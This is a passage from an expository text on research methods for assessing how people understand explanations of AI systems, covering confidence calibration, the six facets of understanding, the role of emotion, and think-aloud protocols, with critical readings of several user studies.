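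Chance explains part of this pattern. If everyone guessed on 20 two-way questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 questions. At 70% and 55% correctness the standard deviations were 2.6 and 2.5, so people's scores differed mainly by luck, which no rating could have tracked. The result at 85% is more informative because scores varied more (a standard deviation of 3.6 questions) and some people did predict well. Even there, most of the ratings were unrelated to accuracy.

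Even with fully correct explanations, the ratings seemed informative only among the 23 people who predicted well, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.33. Among the other 28 people, the correlations were near zero. These groups are too small for firm conclusions. With 23 people, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.65.

The level of the ratings is a clearer reason to be cautious about them. In the groups at 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% of people, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI works, but nobody in either group got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right.

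### Calibration and resolution

A single rating at the end can't show which answers a person was sure of, so researchers ask for confidence after every question, usually as a percentage, and compare it with the answers in two ways.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, gives the standard example: someone who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements should be right about 70% of the time. *Resolution* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, with higher confidence on the right ones.

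Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions about the refused loan. Both get six right, and both report an average confidence of 80%.

| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| Ben | 70% | 95% | 80% |

Both are overconfident by 20 percentage points, because their confidence averaged 80% and they were right 60% of the time. But Ana is 25 points more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, and the reverse is true of Ben. If each could check a few answers with an adviser at the bank, Ana would ask about the ones she got wrong, while Ben would ask about correct ones and act on his mistakes.

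A knowledge test alone can't distinguish Ana from Ben, and neither can comparing one overall rating with one total score, as with the gap in the FairAware study. Confidence ratings after each question can distinguish them, though ten questions are few for this. Strictly, good calibration means that confidence matches accuracy at every level, so answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Checking this takes many answers at each confidence level. Resolution can be calculated only when there are both right and wrong answers, so it is undefined for someone with a perfect score.

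The terms vary between papers. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which of their ideas had come from an AI system. It correlated people's confidence in each judgement with its correctness and called the result "metacognitive calibration". This is resolution by the definitions above, because adding ten points to everyone's confidence would leave the correlation unchanged. For ideas, the correlations were about 0.23 when people had worked entirely with AI or entirely without it, so confidence was only a weak guide to accuracy.

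### Confident about what the explanation doesn't show

People's confidence can be reasonable for one kind of question and badly misplaced for another. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of systems that predict the risk of a disease. The explanations were a chart of each feature's overall importance to the model, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and the complete model, written as an equation or drawn as a decision tree.

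For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100.

When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people judged the statement correctly with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. When it did not, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. People read the map and the importance chart most accurately, but these were also among the explanations from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions.

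Average confidence was 72 when the explanation contained the answer and only slightly lower, at 67, when it didn't, while the average share of correct answers fell from 64% to below 39%. If a rating of 67 means a 67% chance of being right, people were overconfident by at least 28 points when the explanation didn't contain the answer.

The researchers also compared people who judged a statement correctly with those who judged the same statement incorrectly. When the explanation contained the answer, those who were right were more confident for all four types of explanation, but when it didn't, those who were wrong were more confident, as Ben was. This reversal was statistically significant only for the importance chart and the complete model.

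Xuan, Small and colleagues infer that the explanations were convincing enough to make people sure of things they had not been told. They may be right, but the confidence ratings don't establish it. One statement about the importance chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how much each feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, so the correct response was that nobody could infer this from the chart. But many people have heard that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, and some may have answered from that knowledge rather than reading too much into the chart.

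Participants had no "I don't know" option, so some who picked the correct response, "cannot infer", may have meant that they themselves couldn't work it out. They would report low confidence, which would make the people who did know the answer look less sure than they were. The researchers checked whether unconfident people chose this option more often and found only a small difference. The least confident quarter chose it 1.95 times in eight, compared with 1.88 for everyone.

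### The illusion of explanatory depth

Researchers can at least compare people's confidence in a single answer with whether it is correct. People find it harder to judge their understanding of a whole system, as Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) found in *Information that matters*. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the other half considered a wristband that monitors older people's health. Participants spent up to half an hour asking the interviewer questions, then voted on whether to adopt the system. Before and after, they rated their understanding of the system and their confidence in their decision.

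Nine people became more confident in their decision, but only four felt they understood the system better. Six felt they understood it less, and the researchers report no change in understanding for most of the rest. In the wristband group, all three people whose self-rated understanding fell became more confident in their vote. People can have good reasons to feel surer of a decision without understanding a system better, for instance because they have heard nothing alarming about it. Researchers who ask about confidence therefore have to specify what the confidence is in.

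The ratings of understanding were hard to interpret. At the start, only four of the 24 participants said they did not understand the system well. Some supported a high rating with a detailed account of what the system was for, while one mentioned television programmes about AI. One participant whose rating dropped sharply explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Others felt they were missing something but could not say what. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps "blind spots". The study also had no knowledge test, so it can't show whose rating was accurate.

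A falling rating may even be a sign of progress. In Xuan and colleagues' online experiment, a chatbot told some people what their feature attribution could not show. They later recognised unanswerable questions 49.7% of the time, 21 percentage points more than people without a chatbot. They also rated the explanation as less detailed, though it was the same kind of chart.

People tend to believe that they understand how something works in more depth than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves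 again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

AI explanations can produce a similar effect. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of individual decisions and observed how they formed a picture of the whole model. One study had 40 people in moderated sessions, and another had 107 people online. Participants felt they understood less once the researchers examined their understanding.

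Part of the illusion may come from the word "understand". *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people asked about how something works may answer an easier question about how to use it. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, an applicant who agrees that she understands the bank's system may mean only that she can read the chart. Asking her to rate a statement such as "I could explain to a friend why the system refused me" makes this misreading less likely.

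A person's rating of their own understanding can also drop without their having discovered a particular gap. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies in which people who had tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. For example, trying to explain how a zip works lowered their ratings for how snow forms. A hard question about the loan system could likewise leave people feeling less knowledgeable in general without showing them what they had misunderstood about the system. A study can check for this by asking people to rate their understanding of an unrelated topic before and after the test.

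### What confidence ratings can't capture

A confidence rating after each question captures a good deal of metacognition, so a researcher might argue that interviews are unnecessary. The ratings measure calibration and resolution for hundreds of people with little effort, and they distinguish Ana from Ben. Xuan, Small and colleagues found without interviews that people were often most confident when they were wrong.

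But a confidence rating doesn't show why a person is sure. Suppose two people see the refused applicant's chart and are asked whether income is the most important factor for all applicants. Both answer "yes" with 95% confidence, when the right answer is that they can't tell from the chart. One thinks the chart describes the whole system. The other knows it covers a single applicant but is convinced that every bank gives income the most weight. Their answers and ratings are identical, but a clearer chart title would help only the first person.

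People can also have good metacognition about their answers and still misunderstand the system. Imagine someone in the curve study who gets 17 of 20 predictions right, reports 85% confidence on average, and is less sure of the three wrong ones. Their overall calibration is perfect and their resolution is good, but they may still believe that the AI goes by the overall trend. They rated how likely each prediction was to be right, not whether the rule they used was right.

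Confidence ratings also cover only the questions the researcher thought to ask. In interviews by Schmude and colleagues, one employment counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm, learned that it also stood in for where a person lives, and called that discriminatory. Without a test question about that feature, no rating would have shown that the counsellor thought something was missing.

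Interviews don't guarantee this information either, as the blind spots show. People who can't say what they are missing may do better with a concrete case, and several of Schmude and colleagues' participants said they would need to see the system in use. A practical compromise is to ask people how confident they are in every answer and ask for their reasons on a few, especially where they were confident but wrong or unsure but right. The follow-ups should also include some confident, correct answers, because participants who notice that they only have to explain their mistakes will start to revise their reasons.

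## Feelings and self-reflection in people's accounts

The employment counsellor who called the "regional labour market" feature discriminatory was both stating a fact about the algorithm and objecting to it. A knowledge test could have checked the fact. Some researchers argue that the objection and the feeling behind it are also part of understanding, and that these can be studied only if people talk.

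### Six facets of understanding

The argument draws on a teaching framework by Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe. Their guide to planning lessons, *Understanding by Design*, lists six things that people who understand a subject can do. The definitions in the table are adapted from a University of Wisconsin-Madison course page, and the answers are invented examples of what the refused loan applicant might say.

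| Facet | What the person can do | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Give a justified account of what happened | "I scored 20 points below average, mostly because my income is low." |
| Interpret | Make the subject meaningful through a story, an analogy or a personal link | "My old bank manager did much the same sum, except that he also knew me." |
| Apply | Use the knowledge in a new situation | "If I pay off £2,000 of debt before I reapply, I should get the loan." |
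| Take perspective | Look critically at different points of view and see the big picture | "Going by income is quick for the bank, but it shuts out people who have just started work." |
| Empathise | Take seriously what others feel or value, even if it seems odd | "The man at the branch seemed cold, but he has to deliver these refusals and can't change them." |
| Self-reflect | Notice how one's own beliefs and habits get in the way | "I was sure it was about my postcode, so I hardly looked at the chart." |

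A researcher can check the answers for "explain" and "apply" against the chart and the bank's rule. The researcher could also mark the answer for "take perspective" against a list of good arguments prepared in advance. Wrong answers are much harder to define for the other three, which is one reason knowledge tests rarely include them.

### Thirty accounts of an employment algorithm

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, looked for the six facets in interviews with 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's public employment service planned to use. The algorithm predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, gender, education and previous jobs, and sorts people into three groups. The service would give the usual support to people with medium chances, give less to those with high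 chances, and refer those with low chances elsewhere for more help. The algorithm compares everyone with young men who have a secondary school education, and it counts caring duties only for women. The service piloted it briefly in 2018 but never put it into regular use.

The researchers recruited people at two cafés, a garage and an employment office, and interviewed three of the 30 participants online. Five participants were looking for work, and five worked for the employment service or a similar institution. Everyone saw a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, from registration to her final classification. Ten people read comments added to the flowchart, ten heard the researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten used a web version with buttons that revealed the text. All three formats gave the same information.

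Participants then worked through three job-seekers' cases. For each one, they suggested support and estimated the person's chances. They then learned what the algorithm and the human employee had decided, and said whether each decision was fair. Next, they told the researcher how the algorithm would handle a woman with caring duties, and why it ranked a similar man without such duties higher. They could not look back at the explanation while doing this. The session ended with an interview about whether the employment service should use the algorithm.

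Schmude and colleagues draw on research on learning to give three reasons for relying on spoken answers. Watching people work towards an answer shows how their understanding forms and helps to distinguish it from recall. Asking them to explain something in their own words gives further insight into that understanding, and a conversation can capture it more fully than an exam.

The study had no scored test, although the researchers could have scored the last two tasks. Participants rated their own understanding, but the researchers assessed it mainly from what people said. They list this as a limitation and suggest adding a quantitative measure in future.

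The researchers coded the transcripts twice. In the first round, they built categories from the interviews themselves, 18 for understanding (such as emotional engagement and level of detail) and 18 for fairness. In the second, they divided the framework's six facets into 21 codes and searched the same interviews for them. They did both to check the framework, because a first-round category that fits no facet shows a gap. Most categories fit, except strong value statements, such as one participant's view that algorithms have no place in this field. The researchers also could not use the facets to separate understanding of the algorithm from understanding of the employment service.

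### "Analytical" and "emotional" answers

Schmude and colleagues class three of the facets as analytical (explain, apply and take perspective) and three as emotional (interpret, empathise and self-reflect). Participants tended to favour one set or the other, depending partly on how much the algorithm could affect them. When the researchers asked whether the service should use the algorithm, job-seekers were more likely to empathise. One objected that "you don't know the background of why they lost the job." People with no experience of unemployment were more likely to take perspective. A PhD student thought the score would give case workers some guidance but was too simple for some cases.

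The word "emotional" describes these three facets only loosely. An analogy need not involve any feeling, and self-reflection is mostly metacognition. Even the job-seeker's objection contains a fact, which is that the algorithm has no information about why anyone lost a job. A true-or-false question could have tested knowledge of that fact, but it would not have shown that the participant found the omission unfair. *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), a short companion paper by the same researchers, reports strong emotional statements that fitted none of the six facets. The framework therefore picks up concern for other people and some self-examination, but it does not reliably record emotion.

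No participant showed all six facets, though several combined up to four in a single answer. One participant questioned the algorithm's low score for Harald, an experienced older job-seeker, explaining that catering was short of staff and that employers would therefore overlook his age. The researchers counted this as explaining, interpreting and taking perspective.

They treat more facets as a sign of higher understanding and say that successful understanding must show all six. But in ASCD's *UbD White Paper* (2014), Wiggins and McTighe say only that the facets "can serve as indicators of understanding". TeachThought's *The 6 Facets Of Understanding* quotes them as saying that teachers should choose the facets that suit the content and need not use them all. On that view, the fact that no participant showed all six is not a failure. An answer with four facets also does not always show more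 understanding than an answer with one. A participant who describes exactly how the algorithm calculates a score has used one facet, but may know more than someone who offers an anecdote, a worry and a vague account of the rules.

People who used several facets also tended to reflect on their own beliefs or circumstances. One person said the algorithm would not harm someone with their education and no caring duties, but that they would not want it if they were less privileged. These reflections often came after people were asked whether the service should use the algorithm on everyone and whether it should use it on them. Those who answered the two questions differently often began to examine their reasons without prompting. Other studies could easily use the same two questions.

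But the link between high understanding and self-reflection is partly circular, because self-reflection is one of the facets that count towards high understanding. A fairer check would count only the other five facets towards understanding, or compare self-reflection with a test score. Readers can't do the first check precisely, because the researchers deliberately left out how often each code occurred. The companion paper shows only a chart with darker shades for facets that a participant used more.

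### Barriers, and who was in which group

Schmude and colleagues also looked for three barriers that Wiggins and McTighe describe: forgetting, being unable to use what one has learned, and not knowing that one doesn't understand. Forgetting occurred across the whole sample, but people with less education forgot more and sometimes could not apply what they had learned. A car mechanic who had read the text version began to describe the algorithm but gave up, saying "I don't know how to explain it."

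The researchers found few people who didn't realise that they had misunderstood. They suspect there were more, because in an interview this lack of awareness looks much like an inability to apply knowledge. A test detects it better than an interview, because a confident wrong answer suggests poor calibration whether or not the person notices a problem.

The text group met more barriers than the other groups, and the dialogue group interpreted, empathised and self-reflected more. The researchers suggest that talking from the start encouraged people to share their thoughts. The dialogue group also spoke more words, which gave coders more chances to find any facet.

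The groups also differed in makeup. The dialogue group included three job-seekers and three of the five employment professionals, while the text group had one professional and nobody listed as looking for work. The average age was 50 in the dialogue group and 33 in the text group. Since job-seekers were already more likely to empathise, the makeup of the groups may explain some of the difference. Random assignment would not reliably prevent such an imbalance with ten people per group, so a study designer should spread the people most affected by a system evenly across the groups.

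### Adding scored questions

The group's later study of the same algorithm, *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026), did include questions with right answers. It involved 31 people in eight small groups and 12 people on their own. Participants first read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm. They then explored the algorithm with 36 printed cards, each of which answered one question, and decided whether the employment service should introduce it. The researchers compared self-ratings, test answers and verbal reports. They argued that questionnaires alone cannot capture understanding because it also involves emotional and metacognitive processes, which they consider equally important.

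The four test questions were about Harald, now described as a 49-year-old former waiter with a knee problem. Participants said whether he could change the data stored about him, which group the algorithm would put him in, what support he would get and whether he could appeal. Someone guessing would average about 1.7 correct answers. People working alone averaged about 3.2 and people in groups about 2.2. One group of job counsellors and trainers got everything right. Without that group, the groups averaged about 1.8, so most did little better than chance.

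The group recordings contain much that these questions didn't cover. In one group, a participant who had looked up the weights objected that they favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. Three of the group's four members changed their vote from yes to no. One of those three had answered only one test question correctly but recognised the objections as "strong arguments".

Schmude and colleagues conclude that working alone helped people apply information, while working in groups encouraged them to explain, interpret, take perspective and empathise. This is plausible, but the result follows partly from the method, because the test mostly required people to find and use information, and those working alone with the cards had nobody to explain them to.

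The verbal reports were most informative about how people judged their own understanding. People said that they had learned a lot from the cards, but only 12 of the 43 participants rated their understanding higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while 20 gave the same rating and 11 a lower one. One who chose 4 both times explained that "this 'good understanding' is much more informed now than the first superficial one." The researchers propose that people rate themselves against the information they know to exist, and that the cards had shown them how much of it there was. They suggest also asking people how much information they feel they have about the system.

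Another participant answered all four questions correctly and gave the same self-rating before and after, but became much less confident about the decision. The participant explained that information was missing about how tedious it would be for counsellors to disagree with the algorithm.

Feelings play a smaller part in the study's results than in its argument for the method. Its codes include "overwhelmed by information" and "fears algorithmic imprint", but the first is classed as a reaction to the explanations and the second as an opinion. The study therefore provides better evidence that tests miss metacognition than that they miss an emotional part of understanding.

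### Fear, happiness and a programming error

Emotion could be part of understanding an explanation, affect how well people understand it, or be a sign that they are struggling. Interviews can illustrate any of these possibilities, but testing whether emotion affects understanding requires an experiment that changes how people feel.

*Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with 24 students. The students answered ten questions about themselves, on topics such as gender, health and political views. They then spent five minutes recalling an event that had made them afraid (15 students) or happy (9). After they made a choice in a lottery, an animated character called Flobi told them the system's estimate of their willingness to take risks and explained whether each answer had raised or lowered it.

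Afterwards, the students named as many of the ten features as they could. Fear and happiness made no significant difference to how many they named (p = .69). The students also sorted the features by whether each had raised or lowered the estimate, which the researchers used as a measure of understanding. The effect of emotion on this measure was marginal (p = .074).

Even that overstates the evidence, because the analysis treated 240 answers as independent when they came from 24 students, ten from each, whom the researchers had made afraid or happy. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent usually makes a p-value too small. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people, gave p = .108.

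Because of a programming error, Flobi gave most participants a backwards explanation of the effect of one feature, their attitude towards the future. In the fear group, 80% agreed with the wrong explanation, compared with 44% in the happy group. This surprised Richter and colleagues, who had expected fear to make people more suspicious. They suggest that happy participants may have remembered their own answers better, or that people judged the feature by their mood at the time.

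The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 people and 4 of 9. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The measure also has a weakness. Participants had to recall what the system had told them, so those who accepted its mistake gave the matching answer, while those who noticed the mistake did not. A test of whether people understand an explanation needs to give credit to those who notice the mistake instead.

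In October 2025 the researchers (Richter, Schütze and colleagues) published a workshop paper with almost the same title, reporting results from 43 people, 20 in the fear group and 23 in the happy group. The effect on understanding was no longer marginally significant (p = .171), and the gap for the wrongly explained feature shrank to 80% against 57%. The fear group reported higher arousal (feeling more agitated and less calm), but the two groups did not differ in how pleasant their feelings were. The experiment therefore compared more agitated people with less agitated ones, and it is doubtful whether it compared frightened people with happy ones.

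The fear group did show less understanding of features that participants had remarked on as mistaken (p = .040). Richter and colleagues think that noticing an error pushed people who were already agitated past a helpful level of arousal. This analysis again counted answers instead of people, and the researchers looked at several outcomes, so the idea needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

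### Whether emotion is part of understanding

Experiments of this kind cannot show whether emotion is part of understanding, because that depends on what the word "understanding" should cover. One objection to including emotion and empathy is that they only accompany or influence understanding. A bank employee could know how the loan system works and predict every decision, yet feel nothing. A refused applicant could be furious and wrong about the reason for the refusal. If understanding and feeling can each occur without the other, it seems a mistake to count them as one thing.

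One reply comes from education. Schmude and colleagues cite a well-known revision of Benjamin Bloom's list of learning objectives, which criticises separating thinking from feeling because "nearly every cognitive objective has an affective component". This gives teachers a reason to plan for both, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since two things can always occur together and still be different. For example, students are always in some mood when they take a chemistry exam, but that mood is not part of their knowledge of chemistry.

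Understanding an AI system includes understanding how it affects people. James Madison University's *Understanding "Understanding"* (2018), a guide for university teachers, quotes the philosopher John Dewey's description of understanding as seeing a thing "in its relations to other things". An employment algorithm is related to the people it classifies, so somebody who knows every weight but doesn't know what a low score would mean for a single mother looking for work is missing something about the system. An interview in which a job-seeker describes being reduced to numbers may supply that knowledge.

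That reply works for empathy in the sense of understanding another person's situation, but not for feeling, because the bank employee could learn what a refusal means to applicants and still feel nothing. Treating empathy as this kind of understanding also makes it easier to test. A researcher could ask who would be worse off under the algorithm and how, then score the answers against what job-seekers report.

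Feelings can matter a great deal to an explanation without being part of understanding it. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) studied people's intuitions about how a doctor would explain to a patient why they have a disease. A computer model that included the patient's tendency to feel regret predicted these intuitions better than versions that ignored emotion. A patient might understand two explanations equally well but feel much worse after one of them. A study that included feelings in its understanding score would hide this difference.

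For most studies, it is better to record feelings as a separate outcome. The amount of concern or empathy participants express should not affect their marks for how accurately they explain the system.

### Feelings as a sign of trouble

The remaining claim, that emotion can signal trouble with understanding, is the most useful for someone running a study. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) collected people's accounts of how they feel when they need an explanation from software. Negative emotions came up in 143 responses, and 47 of these mentioned annoyance. These are people's own descriptions, so they don't show how often an annoyed user has misunderstood something.

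Richter and colleagues have more direct evidence. They used software that estimates arousal from a person's face, and counted sudden spikes while Flobi explained each feature. More spikes went with less understanding, both among the 24 students (p = .015) and in the larger sample (p = .022). The researchers conclude that too much arousal hinders understanding. But they did not manipulate the arousal, so confusion may have caused it, or a long and awkward feature name may have caused both.

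Another objection is that researchers don't need people to talk about emotion if cameras, heart monitors and rating scales can measure it. These instruments can follow a person from moment to moment, and they also work for people who can't or won't describe how they feel.

Sensor readings don't show what the feeling is about. The current life satisfaction feature produced spikes in about 60% of the happy group and 30% of the fear group, and Richter and colleagues could not explain why. They learned from participants' spontaneous remarks when someone thought Flobi had made a mistake. Some people objected to explanations that were correct, and no sensor could have revealed this.

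In *Better Together?*, a job-seeker who was struggling with the test questions said "I'm too stupid for that" and got one of the four right, but still rated their understanding 4 out of 5 both before and after. In another group, the participant who had looked up the weights was "really shocked" by them and got three right. The first participant was upset because the explanation was too hard, and the second because they had understood it. A researcher who recorded only that they were upset might simplify the cards for both, although the second participant's complaint was about the algorithm.

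## Recording what people say while they think

*Better Together?* could explain why each of the two participants was upset only because it recorded what both of them said. What people say depends heavily on how a researcher gets them to talk. In a *think-aloud protocol*, participants voice their thoughts while they do a task. A researcher can also ask them straight afterwards what they were thinking, or interview them at the end of the session. These methods may produce transcripts that look alike but are evidence of different things.

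### Voicing a thought and explaining it

The theory behind the method comes from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report only what they are paying attention to, or what they attended to and still remember. They distinguished three levels of speaking. At Level 1, people say thoughts that are already in words, such as the numbers in a sum. At Level 2, they put something else into words, such as the shape of a chart, which can slow them down but should leave their train of thought intact. At Level 3, they select, infer or give reasons. They may not have had those reasons in mind, and coming up with them can change what they think next.

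If the refused loan applicant looks at her chart and mutters, "Income, minus eighteen... debts, six... so income's the big one," she is voicing her thoughts. She is explaining them if she says, "I'm starting with income because the longest bar must matter most," since she had to ask herself why she was looking at income. She may now start to wonder what the length of a bar means.

Ericsson and Simon reviewed experiments on both kinds of speech. In one, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. In another, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and then did better on a harder one. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently improved as much as those who spoke, so looking for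 reasons seems to change people's thinking even if they never say them aloud. But in a different task, people who described the rule behind each prediction did no better or worse than others, perhaps because they already had the rule in mind.

By 1980, only a handful of experiments had compared thinking aloud with working in silence. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which could not be distinguished from zero. This held for both visual and non-visual tasks. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed significantly better than people who worked in silence. Every verbal reporting procedure tended to make tasks take longer.

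Talking can still affect performance on some tasks even if the average effect is close to zero. Some researchers have found that it makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. The meta-analysis compared how well people performed, so it doesn't show that what they said was accurate or complete.

### Running a session

The instruction should ask participants only to say their thoughts aloud. In the loan study, a researcher might say, "Work on the task as you normally would, and say whatever goes through your mind. You don't need to explain anything to me."

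Most people will explain anyway, because they normally do so when someone is listening. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) therefore recommends warm-up tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone who has understood the instruction says fragments like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". Someone who says, "First I multiply by 6, because that's the units digit," is explaining and needs more practice.

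When a participant goes quiet, the researcher waits for a fixed time (15 seconds is reasonable) and then says, "Keep talking." This reminder is better than "What are you thinking?" because people tend to answer questions in full sentences addressed to the person who asked. It also helps to sit out of the participant's view and to avoid saying "good" after a correct remark.

People often stop talking when a task gets hard, and they leave out steps that have become automatic. An experienced loan officer, for example, might recognise a typical refusal at a glance and have nothing to report. Silence therefore does not show that someone has stopped thinking or failed to understand, and a transcript is better evidence of what someone thought than of what they didn't think.

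The recording should capture the screen as well as the voice, since a remark like "this one's bigger" is unclear without the chart. The transcript should keep pauses, unfinished sentences and changes of mind. If a transcriber shortens "income... no, debts" to "debts", readers lose the most informative part, which is that the person first thought the answer was income. The transcript should also include everything the researcher said, so that readers can tell prompted remarks from spontaneous ones.

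Researchers sometimes also use the recordings to measure how long people spend on an explanation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of over 30 seconds on one type of explanation and 17 seconds on SHAP. These times include talking, so the difference may be partly because some explanations take longer to describe.

### During the task, afterwards or in an interview

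| Procedure | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud during the task | Finding out what people notice, in what order, and where they go wrong | It slows people down, and they go quiet when the task gets hard |
| Recalling thoughts straight afterwards | Short tasks, and tasks where speed matters | People forget steps and fill the gaps with guesses |
| Recalling thoughts while watching a recording | Longer tasks, and tasks that people can't talk over, such as a conversation | People may interpret what they see themselves doing instead of remembering what they thought |
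| Follow-up interview | Opinions, feelings and remarks that need clarifying | It is poor evidence of what people were thinking earlier, or why |

It is better to ask people about one case than about the whole session, whether or not they have a recording to watch. A request such as "Tell me everything you remember thinking about the third applicant" helps them recall a specific memory. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" encourages them to summarise, and they may describe how they believe the tasks should be done.

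Researchers should also be careful about announcing the questions in advance. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments in which 12- and 13-year-olds played a wheel of fortune while pictures signalled whether they would win or lose. Children who knew they would later describe how the pictures differed gave different descriptions from those who had simply played. Participants in an XAI study who expect questions about the explanation may likewise study it more closely.

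### Whether people know why they did something

People can be wrong about what caused their judgements, even when they answer fluently straight after a task. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In the studies they reviewed, people did not notice that something had influenced them, and when asked for the cause, they often seemed to rely on a plausible theory instead of a memory. Observers identified the real influences about as accurately as the people themselves. If that is generally true, participants can say why an explanation convinced them no more accurately than an observer could.

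Ericsson and Simon replied that in most of these studies, researchers had asked for things that people could not have remembered. In one, they asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average. Nobody compares themselves with the average during the shocks, so people had no such comparison to remember. In other studies, researchers asked how people would have reacted to a different version of a story, or left a long gap before the question. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know the things a think-aloud session records: what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached.

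Ericsson and Simon's reply is convincing for questions about what people noticed or considered, but it gives little reason to trust their answers about causes. Ericsson and Simon also admitted that nobody had yet run studies designed to find out what people remember about the kinds of judgement in Nisbett and Wilson's review.

In one of the wheel-of-fortune experiments, a boy could predict whether he would win but said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't fit the patterns. In an XAI study, a coder would probably record that answer as a misconception. Some of the people in the curve study who predicted well but named a wrong rule may have been in the same position. Researchers should therefore accept "I don't know" the first time and record it.

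### The prompts in a fact-checking study

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use a language model that judges whether claims are true. Participants saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and, in two of the three groups, an explanation in ordinary language. They could also open two documents containing the evidence. (The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so a reader who finds both has found one study.)

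Before the main experiment, which had 208 participants, five people thought aloud in sessions of about an hour. In the first three sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, because they could decide whether each claim was true without it. Warren and colleagues then changed the choices to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. In the last two sessions, people paid more attention to the AI. A test of how well people judged the claims could have missed this problem, because someone who ignored the AI could still get every claim right.

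Participants were told to talk through their decisions and warned that the researcher might ask why they did something. The researcher also had a list of prompts for participants who did not voice their thoughts. Each participant judged six claims, so a prompt during the first could affect how they approached the other five.

| Prompt | What the participant has to supply | Possible effect on later claims |
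|---|---|---|
| "What was your first impression when you saw this screen?" | A recent thought | Small |
| "Why did you check the explanation?" | A reason for an action | They open explanations more deliberately |
| "What did you base your decision on?" | A summary of what they used | They keep track of their sources |
| "Why were you confident (or not) in your decision?" | The cause of a feeling | They look for grounds for confidence |
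| "Did the AI's certainty score impact your decision in any way?" | A judgement about influence | They pay more attention to the score |

Only the first of these mainly records thinking, and only if the researcher uses it at once. When asked "Why did you check the explanation?", people can sometimes remember a reason, such as "I wanted to see whether it mentioned the second document." But someone who clicked without thinking will have to invent one, and the researcher won't be able to tell the difference from the transcript. "What were you thinking when you opened it?" is safer, though it still reveals that the researcher cares about explanations. The best time to ask either question is after the last claim, with a recording to help the person remember.

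The prompts did little harm in this study because Warren and colleagues used the sessions to improve their materials, but the prompts would have been a serious problem if the researchers had used the sessions to measure how often people open explanations.

A deeper problem with the question about the certainty score is that participants can report noticing the score, but their reports don't show whether it changed their decisions. In the main experiment, people followed the AI in 63% of decisions when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. They said they had based their decision on the score in 31% of cases. These figures are consistent with each other, but they don't show that the reports were accurate. The high-certainty claims were different from the low-certainty ones, so the claims themselves may explain the gap between 63% and 47%. To find out whether the score changed decisions,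 a researcher has to show different people different scores for the same claim.

Giving people a list of options to tick does not solve the problem. One group in the experiment saw an explanation that only repeated the verdict and the certainty score, yet they ticked "AI explanation" as a basis for 34% of their decisions.

### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

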